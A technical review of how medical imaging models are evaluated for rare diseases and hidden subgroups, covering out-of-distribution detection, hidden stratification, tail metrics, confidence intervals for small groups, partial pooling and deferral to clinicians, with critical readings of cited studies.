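Weights and thresholds don't help with a disease that has no label. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag images that don't belong to any class the model was trained on, so that the system can pass them to a person.

One approach measures the distance from an image's embedding $h$ to each known class. The Mahalanobis distance,

$$d_c(h)^2 = (h-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu_c),$$

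takes the difference from the class average $\mu_c$ and scales it by $\Sigma$, which describes how much the embeddings usually vary in each direction. With a single number, this is the difference divided by the standard deviation. If even the nearest class is too far away, the detector reports the image as unknown.

Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, used this distance to look for drug damage in mouse livers. They trained a network to outline healthy tissue and several common lesions, and set a separate distance limit for each class because some classes vary more than others. They kept two kinds of finding out of training: dying single cells, and defects from staining or processing. The system recognised 89.4% of these as unknown and classified only 0.16% of all abnormal tissue as healthy. (The second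 figure counts a lesion as found even if it received the wrong name.)

Another approach is to train a model only on normal tissue, which is easy to collect, and treat every departure from it as an anomaly. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 such methods. Some learn to reconstruct normal images and flag whatever they reconstruct badly, although a powerful network may also reconstruct a tumour well and so miss it. Others store the embeddings of normal tiles and flag any tile that is far from all of them. Still others train on artificial defects, which may not resemble real disease.

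Such a detector can respond to a disease that nobody anticipated, but it also flags every common disease, so a pathologist can't use it to tell whether a tumour is unusual. Developers normally decide when to stop training by checking results on abnormal examples, but for a very rare disease they may have none.

Kahya and colleagues designed a detector for whole slides, called ZIO, that needs no training beyond that of an existing foundation model for images and text:

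1. It converts the name of each known disease into a text embedding, and one example slide of the disease into an image embedding.
2. It averages the two to get a prototype for that disease.
3. It compares a new slide with every prototype and takes the highest cosine similarity as the slide's score.
4. It reports the slide as unknown if the score is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that 95% of slides of known diseases pass.

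In the main test, the known diseases were the two most common types of lung cancer. ZIO separated them from cancers of other organs with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99, and on average it did better than all 40 other methods. Those methods used a network designed for images that the researchers had adapted to read embeddings, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage.

Rare cancers of the lung itself were harder. On 115 slides of these tumours, including small-cell and large-cell carcinoma, the AUC was 0.870, compared with 0.797 for the next best method, the Mahalanobis distance. A separate test used seven rare brain tumours as the known diseases and 118 other brain tumour types as the unknown ones. The AUC was 0.926 with one embedding for the whole slide and 0.749 with embeddings of single tiles.

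Even with an AUC of 0.95, the detector makes many errors at a fixed threshold. At a threshold that passed 95% of lung cancer slides, it also passed 25% of breast cancer slides from the same collection. If 10 of 1,000 slides were breast cancers and the rest lung cancers, it would flag 7 or 8 of the breast cancers, along with about 50 of the lung cancers that the model was meant to handle.

### New disease or new scanner

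A detector of unfamiliar images may react to artefacts and new scanners instead of new diseases. This can happen with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a shift relative to the training data's usual variation in that direction. If all the training slides came from one scanner, the embeddings hardly vary in the direction that distinguishes scanners. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.1 in that direction and 0.5 in the direction that distinguishes diseases. A new scanner that shifts the embedding by 0.5 produces a distance of 5, while a new disease that shifts it by 1 produces a distance of only 2. Adding slides from several scanners to the training data would increase the variation in the scanner direction and so reduce the new scanner's distance.

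Graf and colleagues' system gives unfamiliar lesions and staining defects the same "unknown" label. Healthy liver tissue also scored as unusual if it had little stored sugar or came from the edge of a section. ZIO detected slides with a different kind of stain almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999), much better than it detected a rare lung cancer. Kahya and colleagues cite earlier work in which pathology detectors did not transfer well to data from outside hospitals.

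Their own results provide some evidence on the other side. The known lung cancers in the main test came from a collection called CPTAC. If ZIO had mainly recognised the collection, unknown cancers from CPTAC should have been harder to detect than the same cancers from elsewhere. The AUCs were nearly the same:

| Unknown cancer | From CPTAC | From TCGA | From PLCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
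| Colon | 0.987 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| Pancreas | 0.966 | 0.972 | not tested |
| Glioblastoma (brain) | 0.989 | 0.991 | not tested |

This suggests that differences between the collections contributed little, at least for cancers of other organs. Differences between hospitals within CPTAC could still have contributed.

The test on rare lung cancers has no such control. The known cancers came from TCGA and the rare ones from PLCO, a screening trial, so both the disease and the source of the slides differed. The study's data include 623 PLCO slides of the two common lung cancers, which could separate these two effects. If ZIO also scored those slides as less familiar than the TCGA slides, part of the 0.870 would reflect the change of source.

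## Finding failing groups that nobody labelled

Scoring a group separately, or giving it its own weight or threshold, requires knowing which images belong to it, but many important groups have no label. Hidden stratification occurs when one labelled class contains unlabelled groups on which a model performs differently. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, which look different and may not be equally easy to detect.

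### Chest drains, subtle fractures and worn joints

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification". Its most serious example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH's public chest radiographs and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

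The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the cases had already been treated with a drain. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the figures aren't quite consistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 0.91. They also report that positive calls were correct 90% of the time for cases with drains and 60% for cases without. Much of that difference could come from group size alone. If both groups share the same false alarms and the network detects cases equally well in each, 90% precision in one group implies only 69% in a group a quarter of its size.

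The gap also doesn't prove that the network recognises drains. Patients with a small pneumothorax often don't need a drain, and a small pneumothorax is harder to see. Digitally removing the drains from the images and rerunning the network would test this more directly.

The hip-fracture example involves no misleading cue. A network that detected fractures on pelvic X-rays from an Australian hospital had an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 0.981 on 643 fractures. But sensitivity was 0.900 for the 38 subtle fractures and 0.911 for the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. About seven of the roughly 12 fractures the network missed were cervical, although only 13% of all the fractures were.

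A hidden group can also be large. In MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", 43% of the abnormal images showed worn joints. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for worn joints. Poor labels are a likely cause, since only 60% of the images with worn joints had the label "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure matters much to patients, because worn joints are rarely an urgent or surprising finding.

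Not every model fails in this way. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification* reports that a more comprehensively trained network had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and did not do meaningfully worse in any subgroup tested. The study counted only differences above 0.05 as clinically significant, so it could have missed a small gap, but not one as large as the 0.17 gap between patients with and without drains.

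### Labelling, auditing and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used three methods to find hidden groups.

*Labelling finer classes.* Experts list the subtypes that might matter and label them in the test set, as they did for the hip fractures. The training set can keep its coarse labels. This measures performance directly for every group on the list but misses any group that nobody thought of. The work is slow, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date. Homeyer and colleagues recommend marking such groups in pathology test sets. They include groups defined by scanner or patient characteristics, which can be marked only if someone has recorded that information.

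*Auditing errors.* An expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. Nobody has to list the groups in advance, but the expert has to recognise what the errors have in common. Rare groups are easy to overlook because they produce few errors. The hip-fracture network missed only about four subtle fractures. Error auditing is now part of a more formal procedure, the medical algorithmic audit, and Oakden-Rayner's thesis (2022) includes an audit of a hip-fracture detector.

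In clustering, software groups the images and looks for a group with many errors, a task also known as slice discovery. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided the network's embeddings of all the test images in one class into two, three, four and then five clusters. Each time, they picked the two clusters with the largest difference in error rate, ignoring any with 100 images or fewer. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart.

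Clustering worked well for pneumothorax. Drains were present in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. It failed on MURA, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of the images in the high-error cluster and 26% of those in the low-error cluster, and worn joints in 12% and 8%. Clustering can find a group only if the embedding separates it from the rest, and a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster share.

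### Groups that follow the model's own predictions

A large gap between clusters doesn't always mean that the model is failing a group of patients. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on chest radiographs. They clustered 22,281 test images into 15 groups, using the network's predictions and embeddings from a non-medical model trained on images and text. They compared these with 17 groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex, race and the direction of the X-rays.

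Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups and from 0.80 to 0.94 across the recorded ones. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that clustering exposes gaps that the usual subgroup analysis misses.

The worst group weakens that conclusion. It consists almost entirely of images that the network called positive, so its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity 0.02. Its accuracy is therefore the share of positive calls that are correct, here 61%. The results for the whole test set imply that just under 60% of all positive calls are correct, so the network's positive calls are no less reliable in this group than overall. Groups made up mostly of negative calls have low sensitivity for the same reason. Clustering on predictions will produce such gaps even if the model treats all patients alike. A fairer comparison would use random groups with the same mix of predicted scores.

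Other results are more useful because an expert could examine the images to find out what is missing from the records. In two of the groups, most patients had support devices such as tubes, and nothing else on record clearly distinguished the two groups, yet sensitivity was 0.39 ± 0.18 in one and 0.15 in the other. Another group with low accuracy, 0.76, contained an unusually high number of pacemakers.

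### When the embedding hides the cause

Clustering may miss a failure if the network's embedding doesn't show the property that causes it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) argues that this is common, because training teaches a network to ignore differences such as noise and sharpness. Suppose blur gives an image of a diseased lung exactly the same embedding as a sharp image of a healthy one. Any method that clusters only the embeddings will put the two images together, so it can't find a group of blurred images on which the network fails.

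They therefore cluster the images by a property that doesn't depend on the network:

1. A Fourier transform breaks each image down into patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe fine detail and noise.
2. The software averages the strength of all patterns with the same frequency $r$, whatever their direction. If $F(u,v)$ is the transform and $\Omega(r)$ the set of points at distance $r$ from its centre, the image's profile is

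$$P(r) = \frac{1}{|\Omega(r)|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\Omega(r)} |F(u,v)| .$$

3. It clusters the images by the correlation between their profiles, so that only the shape of a profile matters and not its overall strength.
4. It merges all clusters of fewer than ten images into one group of outliers.

The researchers trained networks to detect three lung conditions on radiographs from one American hospital and tested them on images from three other sources. AUC varied more between the clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of positive and negative images, sometimes nearly twice as much. Differences in group size or disease frequency therefore can't explain the extra variation. The result held for three network designs and for every number of clusters from two to ten.

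The outliers had a lower AUC than the full test set in seven of nine comparisons. For partial lung collapse on the MIMIC-CXR images, AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.530, which is close to guessing. For fluid around the lungs on the NIH images, it fell from 0.835 to 0.645, while groups defined by age, sex or the direction of the X-rays had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863. In the other two comparisons, the outliers had a slightly higher AUC than the full test set, so an unusual profile is a reason to check an image but doesn't prove that the network will get it wrong.

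Halimi and colleagues also compared the outliers from their spectral method with those from two established detectors of unfamiliar images. The average change in AUC was −0.086 for the spectral method and −0.025 and −0.032 for the detectors. They did not compare the spectral method with clustering the network's embeddings, so their argument about embeddings remains untested. The pathology results above are also evidence against that argument as a general rule, because simple classifiers could often identify the hospital or scanner from the embeddings almost perfectly.

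Finding the outliers doesn't explain the failure. Neither the patients' recorded characteristics nor the images' appearance readily explained it, so it is unclear whether a hospital should change its equipment, image processing or model.

### Inferring missing patient and image information

Sometimes developers know which groups matter but lack the records to identify them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, present CAPRA, which infers the missing information from the image:

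1. Developers choose characteristics to check, such as age group, sex, camera or image quality. For each one, a network predicts the value from the image.
2. A small set of images with real records corrects these predictions. If only 70% of the images predicted to be "poor quality" really are poor, CAPRA lowers its confidence accordingly. It splits these images by patient to check the corrections.
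3. For each characteristic $k$, it estimates how reliable the predictions are ($u_k$) and how much the diagnostic model's performance differs between the predicted groups ($\Delta_k$). It gives the characteristic a weight proportional to $u_k\Delta_k$, so a characteristic counts for little if CAPRA can't predict it well or if it makes no difference to performance.
4. Developers can use the groups to check the model or to retrain it with more weight on the groups that do badly.

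On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from having real records for 2% to 5% of the images. The table shows how often CAPRA's groups agreed with the real ones on the most important characteristic, and how large the performance gap between groups appeared to be. It also gives the results for ordinary clusters based on the images alone.

| Images | Agreement, CAPRA | Agreement, image clusters | Gap, real records | Gap, CAPRA | Gap, image clusters |
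|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 83.3% | 37.6% | 4.9 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
| Skin | 81.7% | 29.1% | 33.4 | 10.8 | 51.0 |
| Chest | 70.5% | 72.2% | 6.3 | 22.5 | 81.3 |

An audit should recover the real gap, but Li and colleagues treat a smaller gap as better. CAPRA overestimated the gap about fourfold for the retina and the chest, and underestimated it by two thirds for the skin. CAPRA is therefore more useful for suggesting which groups to check than for measuring how badly a model does on them.

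When used in retraining, CAPRA raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and training method, and balanced accuracy in 11. The exception for worst-group accuracy was a method that retrains only the final classifier on balanced data, tested on chest radiographs. Among the methods without CAPRA, this one had the best results on that dataset. Adding CAPRA lowered its worst-group accuracy from 77.7% to 74.5% and its balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%.

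CAPRA can find only groups defined by characteristics that someone chose. It would have missed the chest drains unless someone had listed them. Labelling finer classes by hand has the same main weakness, although CAPRA needs far less labelling.

### Images on which better models do worse

Hidden groups could also affect which model a hospital should choose. Developers often assume that models with higher accuracy than others on data from familiar hospitals will also do better than others at a new one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested this with about 1,800 models that classify chest radiographs as showing some abnormality or none. They trained the models on four public datasets and tested them on 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital. Across the models,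 the correlation between accuracy on the familiar sources and accuracy at the new hospital was 0.86.

Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a set of images from the new hospital on which this relationship reverses. Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ classifies image $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the search selects image $j$. The method looks for

$$\min_{s}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(a_i,\, b_i(s)\big), \qquad b_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j s_j Z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j s_j = S,$$

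where $a_i$ is model $i$'s accuracy on the familiar sources and $S$ is the number of images to select. (The method rescales both accuracies before it correlates them.) Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the search lets $s_j$ take values between 0 and 1 and improves them step by step.

With 55,000 images selected, or 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60 according to the main results and −0.46 according to a more detailed table. The researchers repeated the search on Camelyon, using 944 models that detect tumour in lymph-node tiles and two hospitals that had supplied no training data. These are some of the detailed results:

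| New hospital | Images selected | Chosen images | Chosen images, by rank | Random images | Hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 10,000 of 71,433 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| Chest radiographs | 50,000 | −0.83 | −0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Chest radiographs | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chest radiographs | 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 30,000 of 129,838 | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
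| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The "by rank" column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. For the chest radiographs, it confirms the reversal. For hospital 5, the correlation by rank is positive, which suggests that a few unusual models caused the correlation of −0.62. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions hold by rank, but this result does not.

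### Choosing a model

The evidence still supports choosing the model with the best average if nothing else is known. If the accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.86 means that when two models are picked at random, the one that does better on the familiar sources will also do better at the new hospital 83% of the time. On the chosen 55,000 images, that model will do worse than the other 65% to 70% of the time, depending on which of the two reported correlations is right.

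MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* makes a stronger claim, quoting Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data." A negative correlation across 1,800 models doesn't establish that, because the trend includes many weak models and may not hold among the few best ones, which are the ones a hospital would choose between.

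The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. Because they do better overall at the new hospital, they must gain more than 3.3 percentage points on the remaining 16,433 images for every point they lose on the 55,000 chosen images.

The figure of 75% also exaggerates how many images are affected. Suppose weaker models are right on 80% of a core of 10,000 images and stronger models on 60%. Adding 45,000 images that every model classifies correctly changes those accuracies to 96% and 93%. The models stay in the same order, so the rank correlation is unchanged, but the subset is more than five times as large. The 55,000 radiographs may likewise contain many images that better and worse models classify equally well.

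### Would a search always find bad images?

An obvious objection to OODSelect is that anyone who searches through enough subsets will find one with a bad result. Even if models made their errors at random, the weaker models would get some images right that the stronger ones got wrong, and selecting those images would produce a negative correlation.

Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by running the search on 60% of the models, adjusting it on another 20% and calculating the correlations on the last 20%. If the pattern were due only to chance errors, the correlation on new models would return to about 0.84, its value for random images. Instead it stayed negative, even when the models used for the search and the test came from different families of network design, though it was then weaker. This is convincing evidence that the pattern isn't specific to the models used in the search,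 and that better models do tend to make more errors on some of these images.

The comparison with the hardest images is less conclusive. The correlation is 0.80 for the hardest 50,000 radiographs, so difficulty alone can't explain the reversal. It is zero for the hardest 1,000, but this is uninformative if nearly every model gets them all wrong.

Wrong labels could also produce the pattern. If an image clearly shows disease but its label says "no finding", a good model will call it abnormal and be marked wrong, while a model that guesses will be marked right half the time. Better models would therefore score worse on mislabelled images. But among general image-and-text models tested without training on the task, the better ones also did better on the chosen radiographs, with a correlation of 0.94, which counts against this explanation. Wrong labels should have lowered the better models' scores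 here too, although these models may have been too inaccurate for the effect to show. Having radiologists relabel a sample of the chosen images would be a better test.

The evidence that the images form a clinically meaningful group is weak. A category of pleural abnormalities (those of the lining around the lungs) appeared in 68% of the chosen radiographs and 61% of the full set. Sex, race and the presence of support devices also differed significantly. But with so many images, even small differences are statistically significant, and a doctor could not use these differences to tell whether a new patient belongs to the group. The researchers could instead have calculated the correlation for all patients with pleural abnormalities. For Camelyon, they had no information that could explain what the chosen tiles have in common.

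OODSelect's selection was tested on new models but not on new images. A test on new images could train a classifier to recognise the chosen images, apply it to other patients from the same hospital, and check whether better models also do worse on the patients it picks out. OODSelect is evidence that an average can hide a reversal, but until someone runs such a test, it doesn't give a hospital a group of patients to watch for.

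## Measuring performance on few and difficult cases

Once developers know which group a model may be failing, they have to choose a score and measure how badly it fails, often from a few dozen cases. Several scores describe the tail, the cases or groups on which a model does worst. The tail often includes rare cases, but it can include common ones too.

### Five scores for the tail

The 40 cancer slides below are invented. Two models give each slide a probability of cancer, and anything above 0.5 counts as a detection.

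| Type of cancer | Slides | Model A's probabilities | Model B's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 36 | 0.95 on 35 slides, 0.40 on 1 | 0.80 on 32 slides, 0.40 on 4 |
| Rare | 4 | 0.90 on 1 slide, 0.10 on 3 | 0.70 on 3 slides, 0.30 on 1 |

Model A has the better average, but model B does better on every tail score.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity | 0.900 | 0.875 |
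| Sensitivity by group (common, rare) | 0.97, 0.25 | 0.89, 0.75 |
| Worst-group sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gap between common and rare cases | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Mean probability in the worst tenth | 0.175 | 0.375 |
| Rare-case calibration error | 0.65 | 0.05 |

*Sensitivity by group at one fixed threshold* measures how many patients with disease in each group the model will miss at a hospital's current setting, which a separate AUC for each group can't do. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) give a chest radiograph example in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging. At a shared threshold, their model wrongly cleared patients with disease more often in some racial groups than in others, although AUC did not differ significantly between the groups.

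*Worst-group performance* is the lowest of the group scores, $\min_g m_g$. It answers how far performance falls in any group that someone has labelled.

*The gap*, $P_{\text{common}} - P_{\text{rare}}$, shows whether a model does worse on rare cases than on common ones. Azhir and colleagues propose it as a routine check. The gap can also close because the model gets worse on common cases, and a model that finds half of each type has a gap of zero, so the gap needs to be reported with both sensitivities.

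*The mean of the worst tenth* doesn't require group labels. If $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ are the probabilities that a model gives to the correct answer, in ascending order, the score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}, \qquad k = \frac{n}{10}.$$

This score is the conditional value at risk used in finance when it is calculated on losses instead of probabilities. It measures how bad the worst cases are, whichever group they belong to. Model A's worst four slides are three rare cancers and a common one, while model B's are one rare cancer and three common ones. The score needs graded values such as probabilities or the tile margins of Grisi and colleagues. With only hits and misses, both models would score zero, because each misses at least a tenth of the slides. Wrong labels also collect in the worst tenth. If 2% of 1,000 slides have wrong labels and a good model gives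 those slides its lowest scores, they make up a fifth of the worst tenth.

*Rare-case calibration error* answers whether the model's confidence is justified on rare cases. Azhir and colleagues define it as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rare},\, \text{confidence}) - \text{confidence}\,\big| .$$

Model A has a confidence of 0.90 on all four rare slides, since a 0.10 probability of cancer is a 0.90 probability of no cancer. It is right on one of the four, so its accuracy is 0.25 and the error is 0.90 − 0.25, or 0.65.

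This score misleads when the diagnosis defines the rare group, as it does here. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 slides a 0.30 probability of cancer. It calls them all healthy with a confidence of 0.70, and is right on 70 slides but wrong on all 30 cancers. The score is therefore fair only for groups that a hospital can identify before the diagnosis, such as children or biopsies from an unusual organ.

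Sutariya and Petersen warn that small groups also look worse calibrated than large ones. If a model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.90, chance alone produces an average apparent error of about 0.04 in a group of 30 and 0.004 in a group of 3,000. Their toolbox uses a version of the score that corrects for this.

### What thirty cases can show

If a model finds 27 of 30 rare cancers, its measured sensitivity is 0.90. The Wilson interval gives the range of true sensitivities that are compatible with such a result. For a measured share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, it is

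$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 0.74 to 0.97, so the model might miss one rare cancer in four or one in thirty. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 0.79 to 1.01, which is too optimistic at the lower end and impossible at the upper one.

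A model that misses none of 30 cases could still have a miss rate of about 10%. If its true miss rate is $q$, the probability of no misses in 30 cases is $(1-q)^{30}$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches 0.095. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% by the same standard takes about 300 cases without a miss.

Comparing two models on the same 30 cases is also hard, because only the cases on which they disagree provide evidence that one is better. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, one model must find at least six cancers that the other misses, and six is enough only if the other model finds none that the first misses.

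### The lowest of many groups

The lowest of many group scores is often low only by chance, as the earlier example of 20 groups showed. With 20 groups of 30 cases each and a true sensitivity of 0.90 in every group, the lowest measured sensitivity averages about 0.79 and the highest about 0.99, a gap of 0.20 due only to chance.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common summaries of differences between groups all have this upward bias. For the variance between groups they give an exact expression:

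$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2 ,$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance that chance adds to group $k$'s score. In the example, each $\sigma_k^2$ is 0.90 × 0.10/30, or 0.003, so an observed variance of 0.003 means no true difference at all. Subtracting the chance variance removes the bias. Researchers often calculate intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from their own data, and this adds the chance variance a second time. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract it twice. On a public dataset about incomes, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups and the corrected one didn't.

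The correction estimates how much groups differ overall, but it can't identify the group that is failing. That takes a separate test for each group, with a stricter standard because there are many tests. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which for 20 groups requires the strongest result to have a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Against an expected sensitivity of 0.90, a group of 30 meets this standard only if the model misses at least nine cases. If the model's true sensitivity for that group were 0.70, the test would detect the problem 57% of the time.

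Naming a group before seeing the results makes the test much stronger. If the developers had committed to testing only that group, seven misses would have been enough to flag the problem, and they would have detected it 84% of the time. A group found by searching the results, such as a cluster of errors, has to be tested on new cases.

To limit the number of tests, Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with its opposite on every characteristic, for example women under 25 with men of 25 or over. This makes the cause of a difference harder to identify, since it could be age, sex or the combination.

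### Getting more from few cases

If a cancer type accounts for one in a thousand cancers, a series of consecutive patients needs about 30,000 cancers to include 30 of that type. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology*, recommend instead enriching test sets with cases from rare groups. They note that test sets also need a larger share of borderline cases, on which pathologists disagree, than routine data contain.

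Enrichment changes the average, but reweighting easily corrects this. The earlier model, which finds 98% of common cancers and 60% of rare ones, has a sensitivity of 0.79 on an enriched test set with 300 of each. Weighting the two results by their shares in the clinic, 95% and 5%, restores the original 0.961. Selection bias, which Javed and colleagues also mention, is harder to correct. A specialist hospital's archive may hold the most puzzling examples of a rare tumour, and a teaching collection the clearest ones. Reweighting can't correct for either. Developers could use a consecutive series to measure the average and an enriched set to measure performance on the rare groups, provided that they report the two separately.

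Pooling cases from several hospitals also helps, since ten hospitals with three cases each supply 30. But a model's results on cases from the same hospital tend to be similar, so these cases contain less information than independent ones. If each hospital supplies $m$ cases and results within a hospital have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ cases are worth about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 30 cases from ten hospitals are worth 25 independent cases, but 30 cases from two hospitals are worth only 12 or 13.

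When no more cases are available, developers often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out. That paper uses a regression across all the groups to estimate performance for those with fewer than 25 cases. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, take a closely related approach called partial pooling. In its simplest form, the estimate for group $g$ is a compromise between the group's own score $y_g$ and the overall average $\theta$:

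$$\hat\mu_g = b_g\, y_g + (1-b_g)\,\theta, \qquad b_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the true variance between groups, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single case's result, and $n_g$ is the number of cases in the group. Suppose the overall sensitivity is 0.95, $\tau^2$ is 0.01 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.05. If the model finds 18 of 30 cancers in a group, the estimate for that group rises from 0.60 to 0.65. If it finds 3 of 5, the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.775.

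Partial pooling usually lowers the error over all groups together, but it makes a failing group look better than its own cases suggest. The result also depends on the assumed $\sigma^2$. SureMap uses the same value for every group, and 0.05 suits a sensitivity of about 0.95. With 0.24, the value that suits a sensitivity of 0.60, the estimate for the group of 30 would be 0.76. Developers should therefore publish the raw counts beside any pooled estimate.

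The full version of SureMap estimates performance for each group using data from other groups that share a characteristic with it. An estimate for a rare tumour on one scanner could draw on the same tumour on other scanners and on other tumours on that scanner. Hospitals that use the same model can also improve each other's estimates by sharing group averages and counts instead of patient data. In experiments by Khodak and colleagues, data from even one other user made the estimates more accurate. They tested the method on speech recognition and tabular data, not medical images.

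### Who sets the weights

Measurement alone can't determine whether to accept a change that helps rare cases and harms common ones. Azhir and colleagues would minimise the loss on common cases plus $\lambda$ times the loss on rare ones, so $\lambda$ sets how much loss on common cases is acceptable for a given improvement on rare ones. They ask who should decide that giant cell myocarditis, a rare and dangerous inflammation of the heart, should have a $\lambda$ of 10 and another disease a $\lambda$ of 2. They think a specialist heart centre may reasonably choose a higher value than a community hospital, and that anyone who wants a value near zero should have to justify it.

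To decide which diseases need separate monitoring, they propose a rarity index:

$$\text{rarity index} = \frac{1}{\text{prevalence}} \times \text{clinical utility score}.$$

The utility score reflects the risk of death, how quickly treatment must start and the potential for discovery. The proposal is to monitor any disease with an index above, for example, 100, but this threshold has no clear meaning without a fixed scale for the utility score. If the score runs from 0 to 1, no disease with a prevalence above 1% can qualify, whereas a disease with a prevalence of 9% can if the score runs from 0 to 10.

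The index is also very sensitive to the estimate of prevalence, which is least reliable for the rarest diseases. If a hospital has seen one case of a disease in 1,000 patients and gives it a utility score of 0.5, the index is 500. But the 95% interval for that prevalence runs from about 0.00003 to 0.0056, so the index could be anywhere from 90 to nearly 20,000. If the hospital has seen no cases, the index is infinite.

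If the index were used to weight cases in training or scoring, two diseases with the same utility score would count equally, even if one affected a thousand times as many patients. This is because a disease's total weight is its prevalence times the weight of each case, so the prevalence cancels and only the utility score remains. Some people may want this, but they should choose it knowingly. Capping the index or using broad bands of prevalence would make the effect less extreme.

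### Deferring difficult cases to a person

A model doesn't have to answer every case. It can defer those on which its confidence is low and leave them to a pathologist or radiologist. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other as the required confidence rises. For the 40 slides above, it has these points:

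| Minimum confidence | Coverage, model A | Risk, model A | Coverage, model B | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.0% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 0.70 | 97.5% | 7.7% | 90% | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 97.5% | 7.7% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – |

Deferral works well for model B because most of the model's errors have low confidence. At a minimum confidence of 0.70, model A defers the one common cancer it missed but still gets the three rare ones wrong. Model A reaches zero risk only by deferring every rare slide. The curve is an average, so 87.5% coverage can mean that no patient with the rare cancer gets an answer. Reporting coverage and risk for each group would show this.

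In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether diagnostic systems' confidence fails on rare diseases. They gave several kinds of system 2,000 patient records, which were structured lists of findings such as seizures or short stature, not images. They separated out the ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000.

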